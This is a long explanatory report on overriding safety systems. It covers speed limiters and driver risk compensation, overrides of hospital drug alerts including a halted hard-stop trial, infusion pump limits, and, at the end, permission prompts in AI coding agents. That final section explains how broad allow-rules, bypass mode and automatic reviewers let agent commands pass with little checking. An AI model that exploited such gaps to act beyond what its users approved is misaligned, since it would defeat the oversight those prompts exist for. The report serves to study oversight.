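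Carmakers now have a commercial reason to make the systems less annoying. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety stars, used to award points for some assistance systems simply because a car had them. According to Which?, it planned to add a real-world drive to its tests from January 2026 and to consider how driver-friendly the technology is, so that carmakers could not do well with systems designed only to pass a test. TechRadar's *Sick of annoying car safety warning systems?* describes the change as a response to consumer feedback. Complaints continue, and McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*, reports that Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery has promised to make the technology better.

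Engineers can reduce annoyance only so far without losing protection. According to Smy, Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is safer to insure but more irritating to drive. This trade-off applies more to lane keeping and emergency braking, which have to predict whether a crash is coming, than to reading a speed limit, where a better camera or map reduces both false alarms and missed warnings.

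### Inaccuracy or dislike of the rule

If drivers switch ISA off because it gets the speed limit wrong, better cameras and maps would solve the problem, but they would do little if drivers want to speed without being accurately warned.

The American inspection suggests a third cause, the form of the warning. The light and the sound in a car presumably use the same reading of the same speed limit, so neither errors nor dislike of speed limits can explain why the light was enabled five times as often. Factory settings may account for some of the gap, and the rest is probably because drivers find the beeping annoying.

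Drivers also switch off systems that don't enforce a rule they might resent, such as lane keeping. Hardly anyone wants to drift out of their lane, but 42% of British users and 56% of German truck drivers sometimes switch the system off. Half of the British group called it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

Most people who switched off speed assistance gave Which? a different reason, that they felt they didn't need it. This is weak evidence that they dislike the rule, because a careful driver who watches the speedometer could give the same answer as someone who enjoys doing 90 on the motorway. In Jamson's road study, drivers who had declined the limiter were mostly within the speed limit at the time, which suggests that many of the answers to Which? are honest. Some drivers may also have decided they didn't need the system after it had been wrong a few times.

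*The presentation of intelligent speed assistance systems in car showrooms* (Grozev, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that gives stronger evidence that attitudes matter. Drivers with a more positive attitude to ISA were more likely to intend to keep it on. In one trial, an educational programme increased drivers' intention to use ISA, compared with a control group. The programme did not make the cars' systems more accurate, so beliefs must have some effect of their own, at least on intentions. One review also suggested that young and inexperienced drivers are more likely to turn ISA off.

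The trials in Britain and Sweden fit this too. The fastest drivers were the most inclined to override the limiter or push past the pedal's resistance, although a smaller share of their warnings would have been false alarms. If errors were the main cause, careful drivers should have overridden more. But there is some evidence that errors matter, because New York's drivers pressed the override button less as managers corrected the map, though there are other possible explanations for the drop.

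The evidence suggests that wanting to speed explains much of the overriding by fast drivers, and that an irritating sound or an intrusive steering correction can lead almost any driver to switch a system off. Nobody seems to have measured deactivation and accuracy in the same cars, so it is unknown how much misread speed limits add to the overriding.

Thatcham's results suggest a way to test whether drivers switch the warning off more often when it makes more mistakes. Researchers could compare how often owners switch it off in two car models with the same kind of warning, one that misreads a quarter of speed-limit changes and one that misreads a tenth. A software update that improved the less accurate model would allow an even better test, because the same people would drive the car before and after it.

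The unpublished European data could also help. If drivers typically switch ISA off within seconds of starting the car, they are not reacting to a mistake on that trip. Switching it off twenty minutes later would suggest that something on the road prompted them. However, an average could hide a mixture of the two, and a driver who switches the system off every morning may have started after a month of false alarms.

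## What drivers change when a limiter holds their speed

Even if nobody overrides a limiter or switches it off, drivers might offset its benefit by taking more risk in other ways, such as following the car in front more closely. In simulators, drivers with a limiter they could not override accepted smaller gaps in traffic, and in some experiments they followed more closely. But on real roads, observers saw fewer dangerous moments with a limiter. The changes are probably too small to cancel the benefit of lower speeds, though nobody has measured their effect on crashes.

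### Why drivers might take the risk back

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the strongest version of this idea, which he called risk homeostasis. In his theory, each driver is willing to accept a certain level of risk. If a safety device makes driving feel safer, the driver becomes less careful until the perceived risk returns to that level. If the theory is right, a limiter would change the kinds of crashes people have without changing how often they crash.

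The main objection is that the theory is very hard to test, because nobody can measure the level of risk a driver accepts separately from how he drives. It also seems to conflict with the record in Britain, where annual road deaths more than halved between the mid-1960s and the mid-1990s even though traffic grew enormously. Wilde's answer was that the accepted level can change, for instance when people have more to lose. That may be true, but a change in the accepted level could explain a rise in deaths just as easily.

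The economist Sam Peltzman made a more limited claim in 1975, known as offsetting behaviour. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, so he has less reason to drive slowly. The argument doesn't determine how much faster he will drive. Peltzman estimated from American data that the car safety standards of the 1960s had saved no lives overall, because extra deaths among pedestrians offset those prevented among people in cars. Critics objected that his figures mixed regulated cars with vehicles the standards didn't cover, such as motorcycles. His defenders can reply that the argument could hold even if the estimate is wrong, since drivers might offset only part of the safety gain.

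A weaker claim is that drivers adapt only when they notice a change and can gain from responding to it. *Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (Comte, 2001) summarises a 1990 OECD review that fits this claim. The reviewers considered it proven that drivers adapt to anti-lock brakes, but not to seat belts. Drivers can feel better brakes whenever they slow down, while a seat belt matters only in a crash.

Researchers can nearly always find some gain after the event to explain what drivers did, so it is best to predict the behavior in advance. Drivers notice a limiter at once and expect to lose time, so they should change whatever seems to save time. They can't respond by speeding up, which Comte notes is the most common reaction to safety improvements.

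Drivers may respond to a limiter in four ways that are easy to confuse. They may compensate by taking more risk in another part of driving. They may delegate, leaving speed to the limiter and no longer judging it themselves. They may feel frustrated, which may or may not affect how they drive. They may also try to make up time where the limiter doesn't act.

### Tighter gaps and closer following

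Samantha Comte, who later published as Samantha Jamson, ran several experiments in the University of Leeds driving simulator. *Response to automatic speed control in urban areas* (Comte, 1996) describes the first, in which 30 people drove through the same simulated town four times. On two of the drives, a limiter they could not override capped their speed at 30 mph, and on one of those it also slowed them to 25 mph near junctions.

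When turning across oncoming traffic, drivers accepted gaps averaging 47 metres with the limiter and 54 metres without it. Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The oncoming cars also travelled at 25 mph instead of 30 on the drive with the junction slowdown, so a gap of the same duration was shorter in metres.

A later experiment gives better evidence. Forty people, in four groups of ten, drove a 22-mile route four times, and all but the control group had a limiter from the second drive on. Among drivers with a limiter they couldn't override, the average gap in traffic they accepted fell from 6.1 to 5.2 seconds. The control group showed no such change, so practice doesn't explain it. Drivers with an opt-in limiter didn't show it either.

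Comte at first called the tighter gaps particularly worrying, because most urban crashes happen at junctions. In 2001 she was less concerned, since the gaps were still well above the 1.5 seconds that other researchers had defined as the acceptable minimum.

The evidence on following distance is less consistent. Comte measured it in both of these experiments and in another with 60 drivers. *Results of Simulator Experiments* (Jamson, Chorlton and colleagues, 2007) measured it on a simulated rural road as part of the UK project. Hjälmdahl and colleagues observed 28 drivers on real roads in Lund, first without the resisting pedal and then after they had used it in their own cars for at least six months.

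| Study | Layer | Following distance |
|---|---|---|
| Comte, 30 drivers | Non-overridable limiter | Less time within 2 seconds of the car ahead |
| Comte, 60 drivers | Non-overridable limiter | Time within 1 second up from 0.5% to 8.3% in town |
| Comte, 40 drivers | Non-overridable limiter | Time within 1 second up from 4.6% to 7.4% in town |
| Jamson and colleagues, 32 drivers | Non-overridable limiter | No change (about 1.9 seconds on average) |
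| Hjälmdahl and colleagues, 28 drivers | Resisting pedal | Slightly longer |

The jump from 0.5% to 8.3% probably overstates the effect. In all three of Comte's experiments, drivers with the limiter spent between 7% and 9% of their time in town within a second of the car ahead. Without it, the figure ranged from 0.5% to nearly 8%. The 60-driver experiment compared different people with and without the limiter, so its control group may have been unusually cautious.

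In that experiment, drivers with only an advisory display also followed more closely in town. The display didn't limit their speed, so a limiter's restraint can't fully explain the closer following. Following closely didn't save time, because the car ahead was slow and oncoming traffic prevented passing. Comte suggests that drivers were impatient, or that some expected the system to keep a safe distance for them.

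It isn't clear whether drivers keep following more closely over time. In the 40-driver experiment, the effect had disappeared by the last drive among people with the non-overridable limiter. Among those with the opt-in limiter, it appeared only on their second drive with the limiter.

The design of adaptive cruise control, which does keep a distance from the car ahead, affects how closely drivers follow. In an American trial with 108 drivers that Comte describes, the average gap rose from 0.8 to 1.1 seconds when the system was on, because 1.1 was the shortest setting. But Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car‑following behaviour after automated car‑following?*, cite evidence that drivers may follow more closely after using the system.

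### What observers saw on real roads

Comte also had 24 people each drive a real car three times around a 42-mile route in the Leeds area, with two observers on board. Eight had a limiter they could not override on the second and third drives, eight had an opt-in limiter and eight had no limiter. Critical events, such as those in which the driver had to intervene, became significantly less common in both limiter groups but slightly more common in the control group.

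The observers also counted bad driving more broadly, including short following distances, unsafe gaps and unsafe overtaking. Those totals did not change significantly in any group. The observers rated drivers with the non-overridable limiter as choosing more appropriate speeds and braking more smoothly than before.

This is the most direct evidence that drivers don't offset all of the limiter's safety benefit by taking other risks, but it depends on the observers' judgement. They could presumably see when the limiter was on, and because each recorded different things, Comte couldn't check whether they would have agreed on what counted as a critical event.

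The Lund observations also suggest that drivers did not try to recover lost time. With the pedal, they yielded correctly more often and were more likely to let pedestrians cross at zebra crossings, even though giving way takes time. Várhelyi and colleagues likewise found almost no harmful compensation in the wider Lund trial.

Comte estimates that drivers with a non-overridable limiter spend about four percentage points more of their car-following time within a second of the car ahead. Nobody has estimated how many crashes this would cause, but we can work out how many it would take to cancel the benefit of lower speeds. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Final Report*, predict from speeds alone that a non-overridable limiter in every car would prevent about 40% of injury crashes on 30 mph roads. To cancel that, closer following and tighter gaps would have to increase the remaining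 crashes by about two-thirds, which seems unlikely.

The margin is smaller for an overridable limiter, which is predicted to prevent 15% of crashes on the same roads. An 18% increase in the remaining crashes would cancel that benefit. However, drivers who could decline the limiter did not accept smaller gaps in Comte's experiment.

### Overtaking without extra speed

A non-overridable limiter causes the most obvious trouble when drivers overtake. Jamson and colleagues had 32 people drive along a simulated rural road with a 60 mph limit. At intervals an extra lane opened for 150, 200 or 350 metres, giving them a chance to pass a car doing 55 mph. The lane ended in a hatched area, which represented the danger of oncoming traffic. Each person drove the route twice, with the limiter on for half of each drive.

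On one drive, the researchers told drivers that all the other cars had limiters, and on the other drive that only half did. This made no difference to their overtaking, so the table combines the two drives.

| In the overtaking lanes | Limiter off | Limiter on |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking attempts | 152 | 102 |
| Times a driver entered the hatched area | 43 | 42 |
| Hatched-area entries per 100 attempts | 28 | 41 |
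| Average top speed | 72 mph | 61 mph |
| Average distance ahead of the other car when pulling in | 39 m | 9 m |

With the limiter on, drivers attempted a third fewer overtakes and abandoned more of those they did attempt. When they entered the hatched area, they stayed there about a second longer. The average speeds and distances seem to come from only nine drivers, though the differences are large.

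Much of this happens because overtaking takes more road at a lower speed. Suppose a driver needs to gain 30 metres on the other car to get past it. At 72 mph that takes about 4 seconds and 130 metres of road. At 60 mph it takes about 13 seconds and 360 metres, which is longer than any of the lanes. Drivers cut in sharply because they were running out of road, not because the limiter made them feel safe enough to accept more risk. The limiter also made them no more likely to overtake where a solid double line prohibited it. They tried eight times with the limiter on and 11 times with it off.

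With the limiter, drivers overtook less often and more slowly, but ended up in the hatched area just as many times, so it is unclear whether overtaking became safer overall. Drivers might have attempted even fewer overtakes if they had understood the limiter better, but they showed little sign of learning between the two drives.

Carsten and colleagues report that 26 of the drivers came back to try an overridable limiter. They attempted 114 overtakes in the extra lanes with it on and 117 with it off, and they overrode it 111 times. Carsten and colleagues put the override rate at up to 75%, but that is a share of all chances to overtake, including those the drivers didn't take. As a share of attempts, the rate is about 97%, assuming that each override went with an attempt.

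The override therefore eliminated both the slow overtaking and the reduction in overtaking. All the drivers had first used a limiter they couldn't override, so practice may also have helped.

### Leaving speed to the limiter

Some drivers let the limiter set their speed, like those in the UK trials who drove by the feel of the throttle. This does little harm where the limit is a safe speed, but it could be dangerous where the limit is too high for the conditions.

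Comte's 60-driver experiment included a foggy motorway with an advisory limit of 50 mph, which the ordinary non-overridable limiter did not enforce. Drivers with that limiter spent 72% of the time at least 10% above the advisory limit, compared with 32% for the control group. Three of the 15 drivers with the limiter hit a line of stationary cars in the fog, compared with one of the 15 controls.

Comte acknowledges that three crashes are too few to prove anything. The speeds are stronger evidence, but she offers two explanations for them. Drivers may have trusted the limiter to choose a safe speed, or they may have seen a chance to go fast after 25 minutes of restraint.

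Other results suggest that drivers were still paying attention. On a sharp rural bend in the same experiment, where the limiter didn't help, they slowed to 24 mph, about the same as the control group. In the 40-driver experiment, people with limiters reacted to signals as quickly as before. When a pedestrian stepped out at the end, five of the ten drivers with the non-overridable limiter hit him, compared with six of the ten controls.

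Pedal data can't show how much drivers leave speed control to the limiter. On real roads, drivers pressed the accelerator so hard in one 30 mph village that the limiter was cutting engine power 86% of the time on their first drive with it. Comte treats this as a sign that they were resisting the limiter. But drivers who were happy to let it control their speed might also press hard on the pedal.

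In Lund, Hjälmdahl and colleagues saw signs that drivers forgot to adjust their speed without the pedal's support, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Relying on the limiter doesn't seem to have made drivers in the UK trials worse at keeping to the limit either, since they went back to their old speeds afterwards, not to higher ones.

A limiter that enforces a lower speed in fog could prevent most of the harm there. Drivers with this limiter averaged 48 mph in fog, compared with 57 mph for the control group. An advisory display worked almost as well, at 50 mph, so a clear message may be enough when the reason for slowing down is obvious.

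### Frustration and lost time

There is strong evidence that limiters frustrate drivers. In Comte's first experiment, drivers' average frustration score on a standard workload questionnaire was 30 without a limiter, 44 with one, and 58 with one that also slowed them near junctions. They also felt more time pressure. In the later experiments, drivers with a limiter they could not override still reported more frustration and time pressure on their last drives.

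Limiters frustrate drivers less when they can decline or override them. On the road, frustration among drivers with the opt-in limiter rose on their first drive with it but was back to its original level by the second. In the overtaking study, the 26 drivers who tried both overridable and non-overridable limiters found the non-overridable one more frustrating.

Some of the frustration comes from driving the only limited car in traffic. On Comte's road route, other cars overtook drivers an average of 87 times on their first drive with the non-overridable limiter, up from 43 on the drive before. Drivers would be overtaken less often if more cars had limiters.

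Comte tentatively suggests that frustrated drivers accept tighter gaps to save time. In her road study, however, frustration rose while critical events became less common, so frustrated drivers aren't necessarily more dangerous.

Her further conclusion that the lost time is imaginary is probably too strong. She bases it on simulator journeys taking no longer with a limiter. In the 40-driver experiment, the control group got faster with practice, finishing the last drive 130 seconds sooner than the first, while the group with the non-overridable limiter improved by only 45 seconds. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the limiter added about a minute and a half to a half-hour drive. But the groups were small, and in the 60-driver experiment people with the limiter finished about half a minute before the control group.

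### Speeding up where the limiter doesn't act

Comte tested whether drivers make up time once a limiter releases them. In the 40-driver experiment, a limiter slowed one group at two sharp bends and a pedestrian crossing. Later on the route, the same drivers came to identical bends and an identical crossing where the limiter did not slow them.

The drivers' speeds did not rebound significantly after the limiter slowed them. The limiter held them to 20 mph at the first crossing, and they drove at 39 to 40 mph at the second, slightly slower than the 44 mph they averaged there before they had a limiter. Their speeds at the uncontrolled bends did not change significantly either.

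Some earlier studies that Comte cites did find a rebound. In a 1994 simulator study by Hogema and colleagues, an intelligent cruise control slowed drivers on a few sections of road, and they drove faster elsewhere. In a Swedish field trial that Persson and colleagues reported in 1993, drivers with limiters tended to go slightly faster through junctions.

Speeding below the limiter's threshold rose only slightly among vehicles with a record of speeding, so the New York results give little sign of a serious problem.

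## Hospital ordering systems, where alerts are overridden by the million

Doctors and nurses work with software that checks thousands of drug combinations and doses, whereas a driver's limiter enforces one rule. A wrong limiter usually delays the driver a little, but a wrong block in a hospital can leave a patient untreated. The newest estimate is that doctors and nurses override about 80% of drug interaction alerts. They also override 96% of the infusion pump alerts that can be overridden. Many of those overrides are correct. When researchers tested a much stronger block on one dangerous pair of drugs, it changed what doctors prescribed, but it also delayed treatment for four patients, and an ethics board ended the trial.

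### Soft stops and hard stops

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software can check the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and show an alert if it finds a conflict. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes three strengths of alert. A soft stop lets the doctor carry on, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" blocks it unless the doctor confirms, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needs the drug.

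A hard stop in this sense is a limiter that the doctor can't override. Nearly hard stops are overridable limiters, and so are soft stops that the doctor has to close before the order goes through, even if that may take only one click. Hospitals don't use these terms consistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that prescribers must answer before they can move on, which can mean anything from a tick box to an absolute block.

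Stronger alerts stop more orders. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. However, the hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so doctors may have been responding partly to the problem itself.

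### Two decades of high override rates

The classic review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), covered 17 papers, in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The newest, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts alone, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The reviews cover different mixes of alerts, so they can't establish a trend, but they show no sign of a large improvement.

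Doctors override even the alerts that the system ranks as high priority. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 such alerts about drug interactions and found that doctors overrode nearly 96% of them.

These are shares of alerts, so they can't be compared with the 9% of distance in the UK driving trials. Overrides can be rare as a share of prescriptions. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) covers 2,872 clinicians who prescribed electronically for nine months in 2006. According to McKnight's, they overrode more than 90% of the interaction alerts and 77% of the allergy alerts. But only 6.6% of their prescriptions triggered an alert, so they overrode alerts on at most 6.6% of prescriptions.

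### Many overrides are correct

A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken two drugs together for years or that a recorded allergy was really a stomach upset. Some researchers therefore have pharmacists or doctors use patients' records to judge each override against published guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Where reviewers had judged the overrides, they considered between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

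The table uses figures that Poly and colleagues took from an American outpatient study by Nanji and others, covering 2009 to 2011. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered wrong.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
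| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Unsuitable for patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Unsuitable for patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Hospital prefers another drug | 85% | 57% | 37 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but wrong overrides were almost nine times as common among interaction alerts. A manager who looked only at the override rate would worry about the wrong group. Doctors needed to see fewer false allergy alerts and give more attention to interaction alerts.

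Judgments of whether an override was appropriate are hard to compare across studies, though. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Differences between doctors can hardly explain that whole range, so the reviewers' standards and the alerts themselves must have varied too. Reviewers also relied partly on the reasons doctors gave. One of the most common was "will monitor", which a busy doctor can select without planning to monitor the patient.

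Even the clinicians who override alerts most are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices. The practices had already screened out many unimportant drug interactions. Reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate ones put patients at risk of low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it.

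Doctors may also override an alert because it ignores something they know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not. Most overrides therefore involved patients who had taken one before, and engineers could suppress the alert for them if past use does mean the drug is safe for the patient.

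### Alert fatigue

Doctors who see too many irrelevant alerts may start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones. This effect, called alert fatigue, is the usual explanation for high override rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit.

Alert fatigue is a plausible cause of overrides, but it is hard to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue in a measurable way. They argue that if fatigue were the cause, doctors would override all types of alert at similar rates. In the outpatient table, override rates range from 29% to 85% by alert type, so those doctors were distinguishing between alerts, though often badly. Clearer wording about the danger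 might help them more than fewer alerts would.

Volume can't be the whole explanation either. The clinicians in the 2006 log overrode more than 90% of alerts about interactions, even though they received an average of only 81 alerts each in nine months, or about two a week. Some of them must have received many more than the average.

Some evidence suggests that doctors accept more alerts when they are interrupted less often. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* compares two hospitals, one of which sorted its interaction alerts by severity and interrupted doctors less. Doctors at that hospital accepted 29% of the second most serious group of alerts, compared with 11% at the other. For the most serious group, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital used a hard stop for these, so its doctors had no choice. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

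Ray and colleagues would measure alert fatigue as a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A stable override rate would then be evidence against fatigue. Doctors overrode the painkiller alert at a stable rate, 40% of the time in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. But that alert covered only one group of drugs, and a general system with many weak alerts could well do worse.

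The driving trials can't test for the most dangerous kind of fatigue, in which people dismiss a warning without knowing what it was about. Drivers in the French LAVIA trial overrode the limiter far more often than the American clinicians saw an alert. But a speed limiter always has the same meaning, so a driver who overrides it out of habit still knows what he is overriding. Each drug alert concerns a different danger, so a doctor who has learned to close the window without reading it may not know which danger he has accepted.

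Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. An alert that doctors override nine times out of ten can still prevent a serious mistake the tenth time, though the other nine interruptions have a downside too.

### A nearly hard stop that worked and was halted

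Brian Strom's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether a harder stop would work better than one doctors can click through, in a randomised trial first published in 2010. The trial focused on the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

The trial began in August 2006 and included 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians. Half got a pop-up that blocked the second drug, with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). They could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular form of pneumonia. The other half saw no pop-up,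 but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already standard practice.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians with the pop-up were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure compares odds. The reordering rate fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%, which is still a large effect.

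The ten-minute window could bias the comparison in either direction. A pharmacist may take longer than that to phone, which probably favours the pop-up. But HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the pop-up group were for warfarin. The pop-up told clinicians who wanted warfarin to stop the antibiotic first. Anyone who did so and reordered the warfarin within ten minutes would have counted as a failure.

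The effect also weakened over time. Clinicians responded best in the first three months and steadily less well after that, although the two groups still differed at the end. The effect of the resisting pedal in Lund faded in a similar way.

Every month the researchers looked for patients the block might have harmed, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got the antibiotic meant to prevent infection. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial in February 2007, shortly before its planned end. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the pop-up from the control group was ethical, because the pop-up seemed so certain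 to work.

The pop-up group's alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed. It is unknown whether that was worse than the bleeding the pop-up prevented. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require reviewing the records of the patients who received both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received the combination after the hospitals went back to phone calls, sometimes for good reasons, such as treating HIV.

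The driving trials couldn't measure this harm. When a limiter wrongly holds a car at 30 mph, the driver notices at once and, in most of the trials, could override it in a second. A wrongly blocked prescription is easier to miss, because nothing happens, and the doctor on the next shift may not know that anyone tried to order the drug. The strength of the block matters less here than how quickly someone can notice and correct a mistake.

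Hospitals can limit the damage by using hard stops sparingly. TechTarget quotes a review of hard stops in which one study found that clinicians accepted them well, probably because they saw them rarely.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse programs. A "smart" pump has a drug library, a list of drugs with limits on their doses. The nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose but cannot override a hard limit. Some pumps also give an alert when the nurse changes the rate by a large amount in one step.

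The largest log, reported in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for the medical company Baxter.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
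| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

A typical institution ran 223 infusions a day, which at these rates means about 500 alerts a week across all its nurses. In total, nurses overrode 3.7 million of the 3.8 million alerts that they could override. Many of the rate alerts must have been pointless, because nurses routinely adjust a drug in steps until it works. It is often right to proceed despite an alert, just as it is often right to approve an AI agent's permission prompt.

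In about 136,000 cases in the same log, or one in 28, a nurse could have overridden the alert but changed the infusion instead. The data can't show how many of the original doses would have hurt anyone, but if even a small fraction would have, the alerts were worth having despite the 96% override rate.

Souza and colleagues credit hard limits with 68% of all "good catches", meaning alerts that led a nurse to reprogram the pump, but they count every hard limit alert as a good catch, whatever the nurse did next. By their own description, a nurse who reaches a hard limit can either reprogram the infusion or stop using the library. If the nurse stopped using the library and gave the same dose anyway, the alert would apparently still count as a good catch.

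Leaving the library means running the pump in basic mode, where it doesn't check doses against the library's limits. In the terms used for cars, this is deactivation. About 4% of infusions overall were run this way, but the figure was 27% in one institution's data. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a study of newborns, reported 11% to 16%. Staff there said the library lacked many of the fluids they used, so at least some of them were working around a gap in the library rather than a limit.

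Souza and colleagues found practically no relationship between an institution's hard limit alerts and its basic-mode infusions, although we would expect one if hard limits were driving nurses into basic mode. Institutions with more alerts overall used the library slightly less, mostly because of the rate alerts, but the link was weak. Some nurses may still have switched modes after hitting a hard limit, which totals for whole institutions could miss. Finding those cases would require a log that followed each infusion through both modes.

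Limits also miss any error that falls within them. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital study by Husch and others that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 delivering the wrong drug. The researchers estimated that a smart pump without a link to the patient's prescription would have prevented one of those errors.

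## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Nurses override nearly every infusion pump alert they can, and programmers treat permission prompts from AI coding agents much the same way. Users of Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how carefully users check them. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic has since replaced the prompts with an automatic check by default. The check blocks most obvious dangers but often misses actions that go beyond a vaguely worded request.

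### Ways past the prompt

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, typed instructions that can run a test, install a package or delete a folder. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most proposed shell commands, file edits and network requests and waits for an answer before proceeding. It can read files in the project without asking.

The user can approve a command once, or approve every later command that fits a pattern by choosing "don't ask again" or writing an allow-rule. A narrow rule might cover only the project's own tests, but a rule for every command that begins with "python" covers almost anything, because the agent can write and run a Python script that, for example, deletes files.

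Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts. Users have to enable it before a session starts and accept a warning the first time. Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines where the agent can't do any damage. Claude Code still prompts the user before running a command it recognises as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. A setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously" now lets users turn off that prompt too.

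Bypass mode turns off all permission prompts, while an allow-rule turns off only those for one kind of command. Users need to write the rule only once, whereas a European driver has to switch off the speed warning on every trip.

Permission prompts often give users little information for judging a command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

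Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, prompts the user for permission less often. Its usual setting confines it to a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit files and run commands freely. It needs permission only to act outside the sandbox, for example to change files elsewhere or use the network.

### What a 97% approval rate means

The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Users may have become less careful in between, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the more selective users may have stopped using the prompts.

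Approving a prompt is technically an override, but it is often the right decision, so a careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands, and each approves 97%. The careful user refuses all five dangerous commands and 25 harmless ones that would have wasted time. The careless user approves all five and refuses 30 harmless commands for wasting time.

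Automatic reviewers approve an even larger share of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. The other 720 would have needed a user's approval, and an automatic reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. The two products require approval for different actions, but if software that examines every request approves 99%, a 97% approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

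Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably true, but the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many rejections must be ordinary revisions, which most commands don't need.

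### Allow-rules and bypass mode

The approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. Anthropic also published figures on how users get rid of them.

| Measure | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Have written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
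| Start in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

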